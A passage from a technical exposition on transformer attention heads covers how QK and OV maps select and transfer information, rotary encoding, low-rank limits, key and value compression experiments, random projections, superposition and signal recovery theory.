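Only the differences between scores affect the attention weights. In "Cats red dog", scores of 103, 100 and 103 would give the same weights as the actual scores of 3, 0 and 3. The weights therefore don't record how good the best match was. Three sources get a third of the weight each whether they all score 0 or all score 3. A head has to distribute a total weight of 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, which is one reason attention sinks are useful.

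The same cancellation makes a bias on the keys redundant. If a head adds a constant vector $b$ to every key, all the scores from query $q_i$ change by the same amount, $q_i\cdot b/\sqrt{d_h}$, so the weights do not change. A bias on the queries does change the weights, because its product with the key varies from source to source. The toy head relies on a query bias, which supplies its entire query of 3.

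### How rotary position encoding changes the QK map

Llama and many other models introduce word order when they compute the scores, through rotary position encoding. This method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, the score becomes

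$$s_{ij}=\frac{(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the head now has a separate QK map for each distance.

Each of these maps still has a rank of at most $d_h$. Anything in the null space of $W_K$ also stays out of the score at every distance, because $W_K$ removes it before the rotation is applied. Distance changes which source direction a query responds to, so the same two states can match at one distance and not at another. In a two-dimensional head, for example, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (0, 1) have a dot product of 0 without rotation. If each position adds an angle $\theta$, their dot product at a distance of $m$ tokens is $\sin(m\theta)$, which reaches 1 when $m\theta$ is a quarter turn.

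Adding the same constant to all scores still doesn't change the softmax output, but a bias on the keys is no longer redundant, because its product with the query now varies with distance. A head can use this bias to favour certain distances whatever the tokens are.

Rotary encoding lets position influence the attention weights, but it adds no position signal to the values that the head averages. This is why prompts made of one repeated token can end in the same state.

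### The low-rank bottleneck

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a head can produce any attention pattern. For $n$ tokens without a causal mask, a pattern is an $n\times n$ table of positive weights in which each position's weights sum to 1. The paper proves that if the token vectors are linearly independent and the head dimension equals a model width of at least $n$, every pattern has some choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that produces it exactly. When the dimension is smaller than $n$, no choice works for some inputs and patterns.

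The proof of the positive half is short. Linearly independent token vectors can be mapped to any queries and keys, so the scores can form any table of numbers. Softmax exponentiates its inputs, so the logarithms of the desired weights will serve as scores. The proof also multiplies each position's weights by an arbitrary positive number before taking logarithms, which adds a constant to all of that position's scores without changing the softmax output. These constants can be chosen so that the same key's score is zero for every query. This slightly lowers the required head dimension, to $n-1$, in a model wide enough for $n$ independent token vectors.

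Bhojanapalli and colleagues support the negative half of their result with an example in which two tokens have one-coordinate states, 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the matrices are, so it gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 and cannot produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This limit comes from the narrow state rather than the head dimension. If the states had two coordinates, a head of dimension 1 could produce those weights with keys of 1 and 0 and a query of about 1.1.

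A narrow attention head may be unable to favour some tokens, even when there are only three. Suppose the head dimension is 1 and the keys are 1, 2 and 3. A positive query gives the most weight to the token with key 3, a negative query gives the most to the token with key 1, and a query of zero weights all three equally. No query favours the token with key 2, however wide the model is. With a head dimension of 2, the keys can be placed at different points on a circle, and a query that points in the same direction as a key gives that key's token the most weight.

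Bhojanapalli and colleagues connected the theorem to BERT large, which has a width of 1,024 and was trained mostly on 128-token inputs. With more than 8 heads, the head dimension falls below 128. Going from 8 heads to 32 lowered the model's score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, from 90.89 to 90.45, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 85.0% to 84.4%. These drops are small but consistent with the theorem. Adding heads at a fixed width also narrows the values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect on the attention scores. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed setting the head dimension to the input length, and reported that a model of width 512 with a fixed head dimension could match BERT large.

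Designers of large language models did not follow the proposal. GPT-3 has a head dimension of at most 128 and processes up to 2,048 tokens, and later models process far longer texts with similar heads. These models still work because the theorem applies to heads that must be able to produce every possible attention pattern, and language probably requires very few of those patterns. For example, a head that attends to the nearest noun must separate nouns from other words, but it never needs to give 2,048 tokens an arbitrary set of weights.

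### What the OV map copies, changes and drops

The OV map has a similar expansion, with directions that it reads and directions that it writes:

$$W_O W_V=\sum_{r=1}^{d_h}\tau_r\,p_r g_r^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\sum_{r=1}^{d_h}\tau_r\,(g_r\cdot x_j)\,p_r$$

For each $r$, the head measures the source's state along $g_r$ and writes the result along $p_r$, scaled by $\tau_r$. If the two directions are the same, the head copies that part of the state. If they differ, it changes the form of the information; for example, it might read "plural noun" at the source and write "a plural verb comes next" at the destination. Any part of the source's state that is perpendicular to all the directions $g_r$ is in the map's null space, so the head does not carry it to the destination.

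If $p_r$ points opposite to $g_r$, the head writes the negative of what it reads. When a token attends to itself through such a head, the head can erase information that an earlier layer stored there. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV maps reverse many of the directions they read. They suggest these heads free up space in the residual stream.

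Information that a head does not copy remains in the source's state, because the head adds its output only at the destination. Other heads can still read that state through their own value matrices. In the largest GPT-3, the heads of a layer together have as many value coordinates as the residual stream, so in principle they could carry everything. Many newer models cannot do this within one layer. In Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096, the heads of a layer form eight groups of four, and each group shares one set of keys and values. The layer therefore has only 8 × 128 = 1,024 value coordinates, and it leaves out at least 3,072 directions of each state. Another layer, with different matrices, can still read them.

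Ferrando and colleagues describe how heads in different layers can also work in sequence, with the output of one entering the query, key or value of a later one. An earlier layer can thus move a property from a direction that a later head's key matrix discards to one that it preserves. Information that passes through two heads in turn must be preserved by both OV maps, whose product again has rank at most $d_h$.

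A trained head may write to even fewer directions than its dimension allows. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply whole numbers modulo 165. This task discards information. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12 modulo 15. They sorted the numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165 and report that attention depended on these classes and that the heads wrote along a few directions.

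The expansion describes one head at a time, but a single head is not always the natural unit. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, researchers trained transformers on sequences with several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in perpendicular subspaces. The task constrained only the heads' combined output, so the heads did not have to divide the work by factor. One head might therefore seem to drop half of the needed information while another supplies the rest.

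### The two selections in "Cats red dog"

The toy head's key reads only the noun coordinate, so the head cannot give "Cats" and "dog" different weights. Its value reads only the plural coordinate, so the head takes nothing from "red" or "dog". Neither matrix reads the colour or capital coordinates. Changing one word at a time shows which differences reach the verb:

| Text | Changed word's key | Changed word's value | Head's output on the plural coordinate |
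|---|---|---|---|
| Cats red dog | – | – | 0.488 |
| **cats** red dog | 1 | 1 | 0.488 |
| Cats **the** dog | 0 | 0 | 0.488 |
| **Cat** red dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats red **dogs** | 1 | 1 | 0.976 |
| Cats red **the** | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |

The capital letter and the colour make no difference to the output. Replacing "dog" with "the" nearly doubles it, even though both words have a value of 0, because "dog" received almost half of the weight and contributed nothing. So a token can affect the output through its key alone.

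Setting the single key dimension to the sum of the noun and plural coordinates would reduce this waste. "Cats" would have a key of 2 and "dog" a key of 1, and the weight on "Cats" would rise from 0.488 to 0.950. But a plural word that is not a noun, such as "these", would then have the same key as "dog", so the head would gain one distinction and lose another.

The verb's position receives nothing about colour or capitals, but the state at "Cats" is still (1, 1, 0, 1), so a second head whose value matrix reads the fourth coordinate could carry the information about capitals forward.

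### How narrow keys can be

A key only has to help produce a score, while a value supplies content that later layers use, so selection plausibly needs fewer dimensions than transfer. In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the selection half of this idea by training models with narrow queries and keys but full-size values. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better. The table shows the results for queries and keys at a quarter of their usual width.

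| Model | Query and key dimensions per head | Perplexity, full width | Perplexity, quarter width | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 32 → 8 | 35.67 | 37.22 | +4.3% |
| 125 million, Llama design | 64 → 16 | 22.80 | 23.77 | +4.3% |
| 7 billion, Llama design | 128 → 32 | 9.3 | 9.2 | −1.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter result is the most striking, but it comes from a lightly trained model. Yao and colleagues used 20 billion tokens, about three for each parameter, and say that a modest loss in performance may appear with more training. Their earlier experiments give a reason for caution, because quarter-width keys did not hurt performance on a small dataset that the model had largely memorised, but raised perplexity by 4.3% on a dataset fifty times larger.

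One paper argues that the number of dimensions needed for selection grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the number of kinds of token that a head must tell apart, because a low-dimensional projection can roughly preserve the distances between many points. Two small tasks illustrate the claim. In one, the model received eight random pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and had to produce its partner. It reached 65.2% accuracy with one dimension per head and 100% with two. This fits the geometry, since keys in one dimension lie on a line, while keys in two dimensions can lie around a circle. In the other task, each token had to copy the token eight places earlier, and one dimension per head was enough.

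The copying result is limited evidence of what a single head can do, because the model, which had four heads in each of two layers, must have combined several of them. With one-dimensional keys, a head's largest weight always goes to the largest or smallest key so far, and no fixed set of keys can make the key eight places back the largest or smallest at every position.

For language, Yao and colleagues estimate $N$ at about 256, which gives $\log_2 256 = 8$ dimensions per head. But they chose 256 partly because 8 dimensions had been enough in the small-dataset experiment, so that experiment doesn't independently confirm the estimate. With the larger dataset, using only 8 dimensions reduced performance.

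Yao and colleagues also compressed the keys of already trained models. Their method approximates the key matrix by the product of two narrower matrices, uses the first to compute short keys, and merges the second into the query matrix. With rotary encoding, a single merged matrix can't reproduce the scores exactly, because a rotation that depends on distance sits between queries and keys. In GPT-2, cutting the rank of the key matrix from 768 to 192 raised perplexity by 26%, while the same cut to the query matrix raised it by 181%. They conclude that keys are far more compressible than queries. However, both cuts put the same limit on the rank of the resulting scores, so the gap reflects which directions each cut removes and does not show that queries need more dimensions than keys.

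Retraining recovered most of the loss. In a separate run on a different text collection, the same compression raised GPT-2's perplexity by 27.6%. After Yao and colleagues briefly retrained the query and key matrices, the model was only 1.8% worse than an uncompressed model with the same retraining. Mistral-7B, with its keys cut to a quarter of their size, ended up 2.0% worse. It lost more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 25.8% against 29.9% for the uncompressed control. When both models were instead retrained on GSM8K's own practice problems, the control reached 53.7% and the compressed model reached either 51.2% or 52.0%, as the paper gives both figures.

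None of these experiments shows that values need their full width, because none narrows the values alone. A comparison in the same paper suggests that values can also be reduced with little loss. Yao and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter model with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Going from 12 sets to 4 removed two thirds of both the key and value coordinates but raised test perplexity by only 1.1%, whereas quarter-width keys with full values raised it by 4.4%. Under grouped-query attention, each head still reads 64 value coordinates and has its own output projection, so the rank limit on its OV map does not change, but the layer as a whole carries fewer distinct value coordinates.

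### Rebuilding half the keys or half the values

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Santa Clara University compared keys and values directly in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested how well a linear formula could predict one head's key for a token from other heads' keys for the same token. In Llama 3.1 8B, five other heads explained an average of 76% of the variance in a head's keys. A single other head explained a median of 57% in the trained model, compared with less than 5% in a randomly initialised version.

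Training creates redundancy between attention heads by making their key matrices read overlapping subspaces. The researchers measured the overlap by adding up the ranks of a layer's key matrices and subtracting the rank of all of them stacked together. If one head reads noun and plural and another reads noun and colour, the ranks sum to 4, the stacked rank is 3, and the overlap is 1. During the training of OLMo 2, an open model, overlap grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, while the value subspaces stayed nearly perpendicular. Different heads therefore select tokens by similar properties but carry different content from them.

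The researchers then stored keys for only half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and rebuilt the other keys with the linear formulas. They did the same for values, and for keys and values together.

| Rebuilt from other heads | Average accuracy on six maths tests | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% | – |
| Half the keys | 34.80% | 1.97 |
| Half the values | 32.47% | 4.30 |
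| Half of each | 30.04% | 6.73 |

These figures are averages over six tests, including GSM8K, though one caption in the paper attributes them to GSM8K alone. On GSM8K, the losses were 0.75 points for keys and 2.57 for values. The six baseline scores average 36.64%, not the 36.77% in the table, which lowers the average losses to about 1.8 points for keys and 4.2 for values. Nearly half of the loss from rebuilding values comes from one algebra test, on which accuracy fell by 12 points.

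Rebuilding keys also did less harm than rebuilding values in most of the paper's other comparisons. The researchers fitted the formulas on mathematics, code or psychology text and tested each version on mathematics, code and a group of other subjects. The pattern held in seven of the nine combinations. One exception was when the formulas were both fitted and tested on code, where accuracy fell from 58.35% to 45.73% with rebuilt keys and to 49.39% with rebuilt values.

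These results concern redundancy between heads. A value that cannot be predicted from other heads might still vary in only a few directions, so the experiment does not measure how many dimensions a head needs to transfer information.

### One matrix for keys and values

Because keys and values react so differently to compression, forcing them to be equal could badly harm a model. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* by training language models of about 300 million parameters whose heads use the same matrix for two or all three of the query, key and value projections.

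| Projections | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queries, keys and values | 5.11 | – |
| Keys and values share a matrix | 5.27 | +3.1% |
| Queries and keys share a matrix | 5.36 | +4.9% |
| All three share a matrix | 6.41 | +25.4% |

At 1.2 billion parameters, sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 2.48%. Kayyam and colleagues also report that scores on question-answering tests barely fell, but even the ordinary model scored close to chance on several of these tests, so perplexity is better evidence.

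Sharing keys and values works because the query matrix and the output projection can use the shared vector differently. In the toy example, a head of dimension 2 could store noun in the first coordinate and plural in the second, so that "Cats" becomes (1, 1), "red" becomes (0, 0) and "dog" becomes (1, 0). A query that uses only the first coordinate produces the old weights, and an output projection that uses only the second produces the old output of 0.488. The original head has dimension 1, so its shared vector would not have room for both properties.

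Sharing one projection between queries and keys restricts a head in a different way. Without rotary encoding, the score between two states is then the same in both directions, so a verb can give a noun a high score only if the noun would give the verb the same score. Each token also tends to score itself highly, because its query and key are the same vector. When queries, keys and values all share a matrix, a head gives more weight to tokens whose vectors resemble the destination's own and then carries those same vectors back, which probably adds little information that the destination did not already have. On small image-classification tasks, where input order matters less, models with a single shared matrix did about as well as ordinary ones.

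Sharing and compression test different things, because Kayyam and colleagues imposed their constraint from the start, so training could shape the shared vector to serve both purposes, whereas the Llama experiment altered a finished model whose other parts had been trained with the original keys and values. In Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, brief retraining reduced a 27.6% loss to 1.8%. Retraining might also reduce the damage from rebuilt values.

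Errors in keys and values also affect a trained model's output differently. An error $e$ in a key changes the score by $q_i\cdot e/\sqrt{d_h}$, so any part of the error perpendicular to the query has no effect, and softmax cancels any score change common to all the sources. Key errors matter more when the scores are close. If two sources both score 3, raising one score by 1 moves that source's weight from 0.50 to 0.73, but if they score 10 and 0, lowering the higher score by 1 moves its source's weight only from 0.99995 to 0.99988. An error in a value passes through the output projection into the residual stream, reduced only by the attention weight.

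Kayyam and colleagues found further signs that keys and values are similar in ordinary models trained with separate matrices for each. The two matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would mean that they point the same way). Their effective ranks, which estimate how many directions a matrix uses substantially, were 687 for keys and 702 for values, out of 1,024, so keys are hardly more compressible than values on this measure. This seems at odds with the OLMo 2 finding, because strongly overlapping key subspaces should lower the effective rank of a layer's keys. The amount of training may explain the difference. Kayyam and colleagues trained on about 10 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 record runs to about 4 trillion, and the overlap between OLMo 2's key subspaces grew throughout.

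## How a small subspace keeps useful structure

Every head in GPT-2 small reduces a state of 768 numbers to a key of 64. Yao and colleagues use a theorem about random projections to argue that such narrow keys can be enough. But trained heads use learned projections, and what they keep depends on how their subspaces are oriented relative to the features in the residual stream.

### Distances under a random projection

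The theorem is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state it for any $n$ points in $p$ dimensions and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

$$d \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

then some linear map to $d$ dimensions changes the squared distance between any two of the points by a share of at most $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, a squared distance of 10 ends up between 5 and 15.

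The original dimension $p$ does not appear in the condition, and $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. At a tolerance of 0.5, doubling the number of points adds about 33 dimensions.

The proof projects the points onto a random $d$-dimensional subspace and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{p/d}$. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace changes its length in the same way as keeping the first $d$ coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction. All $p$ coordinates of such a vector have the same average square, so the first $d$ contain on average a share $d/p$ of the squared length. Large departures from this average become exponentially rarer as $d$ grows. With $d$ as large as the lemma requires, the chance that a given pair violates the tolerance is at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one violates it is at most $1-1/n$. Some projection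 must therefore keep every pair within the tolerance, and repeated random draws will find one.

A projection from 768 to 64 dimensions keeps, on average, 64/768 of the squared distance, or about 8%. Multiplying the projected distances by $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$ corrects the average squared distance. The relative error of a squared distance then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/64}$, or 18%, so about two thirds of squared distances are right to within 18%, and the distances themselves to within about 9%.

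In 64 dimensions, the lemma guarantees that every pairwise distance is preserved within the tolerance for only 14 points at most, even at a tolerance close to 1. Covering GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at a tolerance of 0.5 would take 520 dimensions. A random 64-dimensional projection of the token embeddings would preserve most distances fairly well, but some of the more than one billion pairwise distances would be badly wrong.

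### Why rescaling does not undo the effect of noise

Distinguishability is how reliably an observer with a noisy reading of the model's state can tell two inputs apart. It depends on the distance between the two states relative to the noise. Suppose two states lie 6 units apart and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal observer of all 768 coordinates mistakes one state for the other 0.13% of the time. A random projection to 64 dimensions typically reduces the distance to about 1.7 but leaves the noise in each remaining coordinate at 1, so the error rate rises to about 19%. Multiplying the projected coordinates by 3.46 restores the distance to 6 but also raises the noise to 3.46, so the error rate stays at 19%.

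The Bhattacharyya distance expresses the same loss as a single number. It compares the probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ of two noisy readings:

$$BD(P,Q)=-\ln\int\sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}\,dy$$

The integral is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap, so a larger $BD$ means the readings are easier to tell apart. For two states at distance $D$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, $BD$ equals $D^2/(8\sigma^2)$. In the example, the projection keeps one twelfth of the squared distance, so $BD$ falls from 4.5 to 0.375. No invertible map can change $BD$, because an observer could undo the map. Rescaling after the projection would help only against noise of a fixed size added after the rescaling.

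### What a learned projection keeps

A random subspace keeps about 8% of the squared length of almost every direction, but a learned subspace can keep all of one direction and none of another. If a feature's direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the subspace, the projection keeps a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of its squared length. This share is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for a perpendicular one. The toy head in "Cats red dog" shows both extremes, since its key keeps the noun coordinate whole and drops the other three.

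For any 768 mutually perpendicular directions, the shares that a 64-dimensional subspace keeps add up to 64, whether the subspace is random or learned. If a head keeps 40 of these directions completely, the other 728 have a total of 24 left, or 3.3% each on average. A head can therefore keep a few features completely, but only by keeping less of most other directions than a random projection would. This works well when the differences relevant to the head lie in a few directions, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that layers pass features to one another through low-dimensional subspaces.

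### Superposition and interference

The trade-off is harder if the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions. Many interpretability researchers believe it does, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about ±0.04 in 768 dimensions and about ±0.13 in 64.

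Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with one another. If a state is a sum of features with unit directions $f_j$ and strengths $c_j$, reading feature $i$ with a dot product gives

$$f_i\cdot x=c_i+\sum_{j\neq i}c_j\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Only features present in the current state contribute to it, so superposition works best when few features are active at once. With 20 other features active at strength 1 in random directions, the interference has a typical size of 0.16 in the full state. After a random projection to 64 dimensions and rescaling, it grows to about 0.56.

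Interference in a key can send attention to the wrong token. Suppose a feature at full strength adds 5 to a token's attention score, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by about 148. A token without the feature but with an interference of 0.56 gains 2.8, which multiplies its weight by about 16. With an interference of 0.16, it gains 0.8, and the factor is only 2.2.

A learned projection can avoid the increase. If $f_i$ lies inside the subspace, its dot product with the projected state is the same as with the full state, and the interference stays at 0.16. A head can also reduce interference by reading along a slightly different direction. For example, suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first feature along its own direction picks up 0.6 of the second. Reading along (0.8, −0.6) picks up none of the second, but only 0.8 of the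 first. With more features than dimensions, a head usually can't avoid interference from all the others at once.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that researchers have built many successful tools on it, but that the tools' success does not directly test it.

### How much of a changed noun reaches the keys

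Geometry alone cannot show which differences trained heads keep. In *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, Murphy (2026) measured this for one kind of difference in GPT-2 small. The states of an ordinary transformer carry no noise, so in exact arithmetic any two different states are perfectly distinguishable. Murphy therefore added noise at all 25 places where the model reads the residual stream: before each of the 12 attention layers, each of the 12 feed-forward networks and the final prediction. At each place, a modified LayerNorm normalises the state, adds noise of equal size in every direction, normalises again, and applies the usual learned scale and shift.

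Murphy capped the total information that could pass through the 25 reads, with each read's share learned during training. He also fine-tuned the model's weights on about 2 billion tokens to match the original model's predictions. Predictions stayed close to the original's when the cap was above roughly 10,000 nats and steadily worsened below that. He analyzed individual heads in a model capped at 15,000 nats.

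Murphy used 80 pairs of texts from a web collection, with one noun in each pair swapped for a random noun of the same category. For example, one text begins "A stranger suddenly appeared" and the other "A visitor suddenly appeared". The causal mask keeps the states at positions before the noun identical in both texts. Positions after the noun start from identical embeddings, so any difference in their states must have come through attention. Murphy kept only swaps with a Bhattacharyya distance of at most 50 nats at the layer 5 attention read immediately after the noun. Larger changes show up almost everywhere and hide the contrasts between heads.

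For every head in layers 2 to 10, Murphy then divided the Bhattacharyya distance between the two keys by the distance between the noisy states used to compute them. This ratio is the share of distinguishability that reaches the key. Random 64-dimensional projections kept about 10%, close to the 8% expected for simple Gaussian noise. Most trained heads kept about the same share. Their key matrices may still preserve other features fully, even if they keep no more of the difference produced by a noun swap than a random projection does.

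Seven heads in the middle layers kept clearly more than the random projections did. Separate evidence links six of them to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. Five of the six score highly in an existing catalogue of induction heads, and an earlier study of GPT-2 small described the sixth, L5H8 (layer 5, head 8, counting from zero), as a "fuzzy" induction head. This makes sense because an induction head can find the right token only if that token's key records which token came before it. In layer 5, the heads' advantage over the random projections also shrank with distance from the changed noun.

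In the six heads linked to induction, only the keys kept an unusually large share, while the queries and values stayed near the random baseline. The seventh head, L4H7, kept an unusually large share in its queries, keys and values. L5H8 and L4H7 both scored almost zero on the usual test for induction, which examines attention patterns on repeated random tokens. For L5H8, the key measurement revealed a connection to induction that the attention patterns barely showed.

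Murphy describes the experiments as a proof of concept, since they cover only GPT-2 small and one small vision model. The noisy model is a fine-tuned variant, so its results may not always carry over to the original. The calculation also approximates the noise distribution at each read and does not fully account for noise from earlier layers. Most importantly, the measure is one-sided. If two readings overlap almost completely, the head has to treat them alike, but if they are easy to tell apart, the head may still not use the difference. The 80 swaps test only one kind of change, so a head near the baseline could be highly selective for syntax, punctuation or position.

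### Where heads read and write

The noun's identity can reach an induction head's key only if an earlier head writes it in directions that the key matrix reads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for such matches in the weights of GPT-2 small. They compared the 64-dimensional subspaces that heads read from and write to, using a measure called the projection kernel:

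$$PK(S,S')=\sum_{r=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_r=\|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

The $\theta_r$ are the principal angles between the subspaces, which describe how far apart their best-matching directions are. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. The last expression is the sum of the squared dot products of every column of $U$ with every column of $U'$. The kernel ranges from 0 to 64, and it equals $k$ if the two subspaces share $k$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular.

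Two random subspaces also overlap a little. Each of the 64 directions in one keeps on average a twelfth of its squared length when projected onto the other, so the expected kernel value is 64/12, or about 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a formula that gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. They compared the measured values with this random distribution for each type of pairing.

| Subspaces compared | Difference from random |
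|---|---|
| Output of an earlier head and query, key or value of a later head | Large |
| Two subspaces of the same type | Large, and largest for two queries |
| Query of one head and key of another | Large |
| Other pairings, such as value of an earlier head and output of a later head | Small |

The comparison does not show whether heads overlap more or less than random subspaces would, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating it as a significance test, because even the closest match has a visibly different spread. Individual pairs of heads are more informative. Some of the largest overlaps between outputs and later keys are between heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads. Information about the changed noun would need to take this route in Murphy's experiment, with one head copying the noun's identity to the next position and an induction head's key matrix reading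 it there.

Head L4H7 also stands out in the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends almost entirely to its own token. Its value subspace overlaps strongly with the directions in which earlier heads write, and its output overlaps strongly with the directions that later heads read through their keys. A head with such a value matrix would pick up much of what earlier attention layers had added at the same position, including traces of a changed noun. That fits the high share in L4H7's values, but doesn't explain the head's queries and keys. Its purpose is unclear, because the residual stream carries the same information forward without it.

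The projection kernel does not account for how strongly a matrix stretches each direction, while an earlier score by Elhage and colleagues gives more weight to strongly stretched directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both on 36 heads with known roles, most of them in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the rankings picked out the 36. The kernel averaged 0.395 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the older score averaged 0.265. For pairings of outputs with values, two general-purpose similarity measures did better than the kernel. All the models tested have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the method leaves out the feed-forward networks and most effects of LayerNorm.

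Wang and colleagues studied the directions in which the heads of a layer write together. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the heads of one layer have enough dimensions between them to write in every direction. The researchers collected 10 million output vectors from a middle layer and computed their singular values, which show how much the outputs vary along each direction. They summarised these in an effective rank:

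$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, but if one is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.38. The table also shows how many dimensions matter for prediction. To measure this, Wang and colleagues removed an output, restored its components one at a time starting with the largest, and counted how many it took to undo 99% of the resulting increase in loss.

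| Middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank as a share of the width | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions that recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

About 1,600 of the 4,096 dimensions therefore contain nearly everything in this layer's attention output that affects prediction. Wang and colleagues found a similarly low effective rank in other layers and in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They attribute this largely to the output projections, which shrink many directions, and suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap. The residual stream can still span more dimensions than the attention output, because the layer adds its output to the stream and leaves the other directions unchanged.

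This finding can help researchers find superposed features. They often search with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of candidate directions and describe each state as a combination of a few of them. Many candidates never become active, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this happens because the candidates start out pointing in directions that attention hardly uses. They instead started the candidates inside the subspace that attention outputs use, and also changed the training algorithm. Together, these changes cut the share of inactive candidates from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with 1 million candidates. The researchers report a strong correlation between low effective rank and inactive candidates but no proven mechanism.

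### When attention finds a signal direction

A head has to learn which directions to read. Two theoretical papers ask when it can, using a model in which $R$ of $L$ tokens contain a hidden signal and the rest are pure noise:

$$x_i=v_i\,\theta\,\xi+z_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\beta\,q\cdot x_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\,q\cdot x_j)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the unit direction of the signal, $\theta$ is its strength, and $v_i$ is 1 for informative tokens and 0 for the others. The noise $z_i$ has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The model has a single learned query $q$ and no separate key or value matrices, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the scores.

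*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) compares this kind of attention with simpler ways of deciding whether an input contains the signal. A plain average over the tokens dilutes the signal to $\theta R/L$, while the noise along $\xi$ shrinks only to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Their ratio is $\theta R/\sqrt{L}$, so for a fixed number of informative tokens, the signal strength has to grow like $\sqrt{L}$, compared with only $\log L$ for attention. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{L}$ by ten but only doubles $\log L$.

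The logarithm comes from the exponential in softmax. When the query points exactly along $\xi$ and there are many tokens of both kinds, the total weight on the noise tokens is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\theta}\,R/(L-R)}$$

This expression follows from a calculation in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026). Informative tokens receive most of the weight once $\beta\theta$ exceeds $\ln((L-R)/R)$.

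| Informative tokens | Noise tokens | $\beta\theta$ | Weight on noise tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 27% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1 | 88% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5 | 12% |

In the second case, a perfect query still spends most of its attention on noise.

Both papers also show that training can find the direction. Barnfield and colleagues trained on labelled examples and proved that two gradient steps are enough to give the query a definite alignment with $\xi$ if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Truong used no labels and trained the query to maximise the average squared length of the attention output. He proved that the query converges to either $\xi$ or $-\xi$ when $\beta$ and $\theta$ are bounded and there are many tokens of both kinds. In 30 simulated runs, the final alignment averaged 0.9965, where 1 is perfect. It stayed close to 1 with 500 informative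 tokens and up to 10,000 noise tokens.

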